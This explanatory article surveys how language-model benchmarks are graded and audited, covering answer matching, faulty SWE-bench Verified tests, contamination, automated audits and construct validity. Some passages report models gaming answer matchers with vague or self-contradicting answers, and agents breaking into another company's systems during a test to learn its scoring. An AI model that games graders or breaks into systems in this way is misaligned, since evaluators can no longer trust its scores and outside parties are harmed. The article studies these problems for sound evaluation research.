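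π can be low even when the two formats agree on most questions. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly without options, and the same 50 plus another 30 with options. The two formats agree on 70 questions. On average, 65% of the answers are correct, so chance agreement is 0.65² + 0.35² = 0.545, and π is (0.70 − 0.545) / (1 − 0.545) ≈ 0.34.

Two methods can also give similar average scores but grade individual questions differently. Judging each option separately put the model's accuracy at about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but this method's π of 0.43 means that it disagreed with the ground truth on about 28% of the questions.

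The comparison somewhat favours answer matching. The matchers graded the same answers as the rule-based program, while each multiple-choice result came from a new attempt at the question, and a model doesn't always get the same result twice. This variation can't be the main cause of the low figure for ordinary multiple choice, however. Chance would produce disagreements in both directions, but in 85% of them the model got the question right with the options and wrong without them.

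*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar success on olympiad problems with short answers. The grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro with a special prompt, extracted each final answer and compared it with the reference. The grader's verdicts were nearly identical to those of human graders.

### Grading exam answers by hand

Many answers in MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond (a set of 198 graduate-level science questions) are in words, so a rule-based program can't grade them. Two researchers on Chandak's team therefore graded about 800 answers from four models on each benchmark. They based the comparison on the 493 MMLU-Pro questions and 126 GPQA-Diamond questions that both researchers thought were clear without the answer options and had only one correct answer.

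The larger recent models that graded by comparing answers with a reference agreed with a person about as well as the two people agreed with each other, and small Qwen3 models came close. Models that judged without a reference did worse, and multiple choice did worse still. The two people also compared answers with the reference, since neither was an expert in every subject. The experiment shows that models can match answers about as reliably as people can, but it can't detect a wrong reference answer, which would mislead both models and people.

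Changing the format also changed benchmark results. On GPQA-Diamond, scores fell by more than 20%, and the best of 17 models reached about 60%. R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma 3 27B dropped considerably in the MMLU-Pro ranking, while some of OpenAI's chat models rose. Chandak and colleagues find the rise plausible because developers optimise such models for conversation.

Removing the answer options doesn't always change the rankings. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots on one day's news questions with and without multiple-choice options. Accuracy was 16% to 17% lower on average without the options, but the chatbots ranked in the same order. Their scores in the main study, which used multiple choice, ranged from 69% to 96%, and a ranking of six systems that far apart is less likely to change than a ranking of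 17.

A model can answer a question correctly with multiple-choice options and incorrectly without them, or the reverse. *LongAudioSpan* (2026), a benchmark on understanding long recordings, gave five proprietary models the same questions with and without options, and graded the written answers with a rubric. In 19% of cases a model was right only with the options, and in 6% only without them. Both answers were right in 21% of cases and wrong in 15%, and in the other 39% the written answer earned partial credit. Options can also mislead a model that knows the answer. On one question, all five models wrote the correct answer, but four of them chose a more dramatic wrong option when they saw the list.

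Answer matching need not cost more than multiple choice. In the experiments of Chandak and colleagues, models wrote longer responses to multiple-choice questions than to free-form ones, often solving the problem first and then going through the options when their result wasn't among them. Generating this extra text cost about as much as running DeepSeek V3 as a matcher, and more than running the smaller Llama 4 Scout.

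### Limits of answer matching

A matcher needs questions that have one answer and can be answered without seeing the options, which rules out questions like "Which of the following is correct?" Chandak and colleagues lost more than half of their data when they filtered out unsuitable questions, with the largest losses in law, psychology and history. Science and mathematics therefore count for more in a score on the remaining questions than they did in the original score. Benchmark builders can avoid some of this loss by rewriting questions or listing several acceptable answers.

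Other tasks have too many correct answers to list. If the task is to draw a network that contains a loop, checking for the loop is easy, but comparing the drawing with one reference network would reject almost every correct solution. Translations, summaries, proofs and computer programs also need grading that doesn't require a match with one reference answer.

A tested model may also try to exploit the matcher. In *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026) prompted two models to write long answers, to give vague or multiple answers when unsure, or to put the correct answer first and contradict it later. For example, where a plain answer gave a factor of one ninth, the vague version mentioned "a factor related to the square of the atomic number". These tactics generally lowered scores. When matchers could answer only "correct" or "incorrect", the vague strategy turned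 a rejected answer into an accepted one on at most 9.4% of GPQA-Diamond questions.

The choice of matcher mattered more. Gemma 2 2B gave far higher scores than the other three matchers on GPQA-Diamond and accepted every answer in some groups of questions. The tactics were also simple and fixed in advance. A developer who trains a model against a particular matcher could find more effective tactics, and nobody has shown that matchers would withstand such training.

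### When tests decide what counts as correct

Coding benchmarks usually run tests on a program the model has changed, rather than giving it answer options. The designer may intend the model to fix a certain bug, but only the tests affect the score. A model can therefore fix the bug and still fail the tests, or pass them by using information unrelated to the task.

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task gives the model a reported problem and the code from before it was fixed. The hidden tests come from the change that the project's programmers made to fix it. OpenAI built this set in 2024 by having three engineers check each of 1,699 tasks from an earlier version, and it became a standard measure of progress.

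In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The company had audited 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the company found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks.

- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow and required details that a correct solution need not have. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the task description. A solution that gives the function another name fails.
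- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for work the description didn't mention. One description covers a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests come from a change that fixed three.
- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

The 59.4% comes to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark. If nobody could solve those tasks without extra information, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best published score was already 80.9%. The true number of faulty tasks is probably higher, because auditing failures doesn't reveal tests that accept wrong solutions.

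OpenAI's other reason was contamination: models had seen the tasks or their solutions in training. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of some official fixes. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these required an `edit_only` parameter that the description did not clearly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned that a later version of the software had introduced this parameter. The faulty tests had therefore created an artifact, because knowing a project's later history helps a model pass without the ability the task should test.

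Agents may also look for information about the grader. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that agents which broke into another company's systems during a test seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

### An automatic audit of 168 benchmarks

OpenAI's audit took many hours of expert work. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent do similar work with a system called Auto Benchmark Audit.

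A collecting agent downloads the benchmark and lists each task's instructions, tests, reference solution and software environment in a standard form. An auditing agent, built on Claude Opus 4.7, then compares these materials to find unclear instructions, environments that lack something the task requires, and grading that rejects correct answers or accepts wrong ones. It rates each problem as minor or major, cites the files that support its finding and suggests a correction. A problem is major if a competent person could not tell from the task what would pass, or if the grading is wrong in a way that expertise can't overcome. In "static" mode the auditing agent reads only the task materials, and in "trajectory" mode it also reads records of other agents attempting the task.

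In static mode, the system examined 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It found major problems in 25.7% and only minor ones in another 15.1%. The share with major problems was 13.2% in mathematics and 14.1% in coding, but 41.5% in medicine and 42.2% in safety and alignment. Safety benchmarks often use rubrics and model judges, and about half of the problems found in them concerned the grading.

A plain answer key can also be wrong. A question in MMMU-Pro shows Fra Angelico's *Annunciation* and asks what kind of place it was made for. The keyed answer is a royal palace, but he painted it for a convent in Florence, so a test-taker who recognises the picture loses the point.

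Wang and colleagues measured the system's reliability by comparing its findings with faults that other people had identified in three benchmarks, one of command-line tasks and two of scientific data analysis. Recall is the share of those known faults that the system found, and precision is the share of its findings that matched a known fault. The higher figure in each pair also counts partial matches.

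| Benchmark | Known faults | Recall (%) | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 21 | 66.7–81.0 | 58.3–70.8 |
| BixBench | 24 | 62.5–79.2 | 50.0–71.4 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 12 | 83.3–91.7 | 40.7–51.9 |

These precision figures are probably too low, since a finding that matches no known fault may still be right. When people checked 56 major findings from 12 leading benchmarks, they fully agreed with 73% and at least partly with 91%. If that rate held across all the tasks, about a fifth of them would have a major fault that the system flagged.

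The static audit also misses faults. It found major problems in 21 SWE-bench Verified tasks and minor ones in 36, whereas OpenAI's engineers had found 82 seriously faulty tasks in a little over a quarter of the benchmark. In SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI recommends instead, the same audit found major problems in 85 of the 731 tasks, or 11.6%, compared with 4.2% for SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI preferred SWE-bench Pro because it found less contamination there, which is separate from test quality.

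Wang and colleagues report that removing faulty tasks raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. The size of the increase depends on which findings one accepts. Removing every task flagged in trajectory mode raised the leading system's score on SWE-bench Verified from 79.2% to 90.8%, but removing only those with major problems raised it to 84.1%. On Terminal-Bench 2, the same two removals raised the leader's score from 82.2% to 90.8% and 87.7%, respectively.

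A higher score after removing the flagged tasks doesn't prove that they were faulty, because removing any group of hard tasks raises the score. Wang and colleagues showed that the system also flagged many tasks that agents had passed, so it wasn't only flagging failures. A better control would be to remove equally hard tasks that the system had classified as sound.

An audit costs about 60 cents per task, or $200 to $400 for a benchmark of 500 tasks. At that price, builders can afford to run one before release and have people check the results.

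### Private, new and varied questions

Correcting the tests doesn't help if models have already seen the solutions. Builders have three main ways to prevent that.

Private questions never appear on the public web, so developers can't train on them by accident. OpenAI recommends this approach and cites GDPval, in which professionals write tasks from their own fields and trained reviewers grade the results. Keeping questions private doesn't improve them, however. When Wang and colleagues audited 220 GDPval tasks, their system reported major problems in 80. If the builder releases no questions, outsiders can't run such an audit or train a classifier on the answer options.

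A model cannot remember the answers to questions about events that happened after its training ended. For the chatbot study in February 2026, Suzgun and colleagues had a model write 150 questions a day for two weeks from each day's BBC reports in six languages. All the chatbots they tested had earlier training cutoffs.

Even without web search, chatbots answered 51% to 61% of the questions correctly, compared with 89% to 97% with search. Guessing among five options would get 20% right, so after adjusting for lucky guesses, the chatbots answered roughly 39% to 51% without the news. Some questions were about older facts, such as when a district of Ankara became independent. Background knowledge can also rule out some options, and the options themselves may contain clues. Using new questions therefore rules out the possibility that a model saw them in training, but not these other explanations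 of a high score.

A program can also vary questions, for example by putting new numbers into a template for every test, so that remembered answers no longer help. Wang and colleagues cite *Saving SWE-Bench* (2025), which altered coding tasks and found that models had adapted too closely to the originals. This kind of variation doesn't remove patterns in the template itself, such as those in VSI-Bench.

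### Construct validity

A benchmark may have fresh questions and reliable grading and still not measure the ability it is meant to measure. Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a score supports claims about an ability that can't be observed directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two signs of it: scores on different tests of the same ability should rise and fall together (convergent validity), and they should be less closely related to scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). *LongAudioSpan* shows a problem with convergent validity, because a model's multiple-choice result only weakly predicted its written result on the same question (AUC 0.65).

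For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and had 29 experts review the 445 that introduced suitable language-model benchmarks. Nearly all 445 had a weakness, and the team made eight recommendations.

1. Define the ability being measured. 78.2% of the papers did, but almost half of those definitions were contested.
2. Measure that ability and nothing else. A strict answer format, which 21.1% required, can itself be difficult for a model.
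3. Choose tasks that represent the whole range. Problems from an exam without calculators use convenient numbers, so they don't show how a model handles awkward ones.
4. State the limits of any reused data. 42.6% of the benchmarks drew on earlier ones.
5. Prepare for contamination, for example by keeping some questions private.
6. Compare models with statistical methods. Only 16.0% reported uncertainty or statistical tests.
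7. Study the errors, to see whether models fail for reasons unrelated to the ability.
8. Give reasons for believing that the benchmark measures what it should. 53.4% offered some evidence.

The recommendations apply to any answer format. In Bean and colleagues' sample, free responses were already somewhat more common than multiple choice, and 81.3% of the benchmarks used exact matching for at least some of their scoring, which can reject a correct answer that is worded differently. The sample's percentages are approximate, because two experts reviewing the same paper agreed only moderately (about 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement).

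### The case for keeping multiple choice

Anyone with the answer key can grade a multiple-choice test, and two laboratories will give the same responses the same score. *PRISMM-Bench* (2025), a benchmark about inconsistencies in scientific papers, uses multiple choice for this reason. In its tests, several language models judged the written answers of eight others. The judges disagreed about both scores and rankings, and some gave the same answer different scores on different occasions. Answer matching is more stable, and Chandak and colleagues found no significant change in rankings between three matchers. But if a company withdraws or updates a matcher, scores from different years may no longer be comparable. Using an openly available matcher and keeping it unchanged would avoid this.

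Low cost matters because developers test models many times during training, as Eriksson and colleagues point out. They also note that the EU's AI Act gives benchmarks a role in classifying general-purpose models. A company whose model is classified this way needs to be able to check its own result. Results are harder to reproduce when a benchmark grades answers by running software tests. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, for instance, reports results on only 484 of the 500 tasks because the organisation could not validate the other 16 on its own computers.

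In *BenchMarker*, Balepur and colleagues argue that much of the trouble with multiple-choice benchmarks comes from poorly written questions, which educators have known how to prevent for decades. They checked 12 benchmarks against 19 rules for writing exam questions, such as having a single right answer and plausible wrong ones. Every HellaSwag question broke at least two of the rules. Removing badly written questions changed the ranking of models more than removing questions at random did. On this view, benchmark builders should try writing better answer options before they abandon multiple choice.

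Past attempts show that writing good answer options is difficult. The model-written options in MMLU-Pro lowered scores, as intended, but according to Balepur and colleagues they also introduced implausible wrong answers and questions with more than one right answer. Even when the options are well written, choosing an answer is a poor test of a model whose users need it to write one. Multiple choice is easier to defend when the real task is a choice, or when a question has no single right answer without the list of options.

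Chandak and colleagues suggest reporting multiple-choice scores alongside answer-matching scores, because a model that does well only on answer matching may have learned to exploit the matcher.
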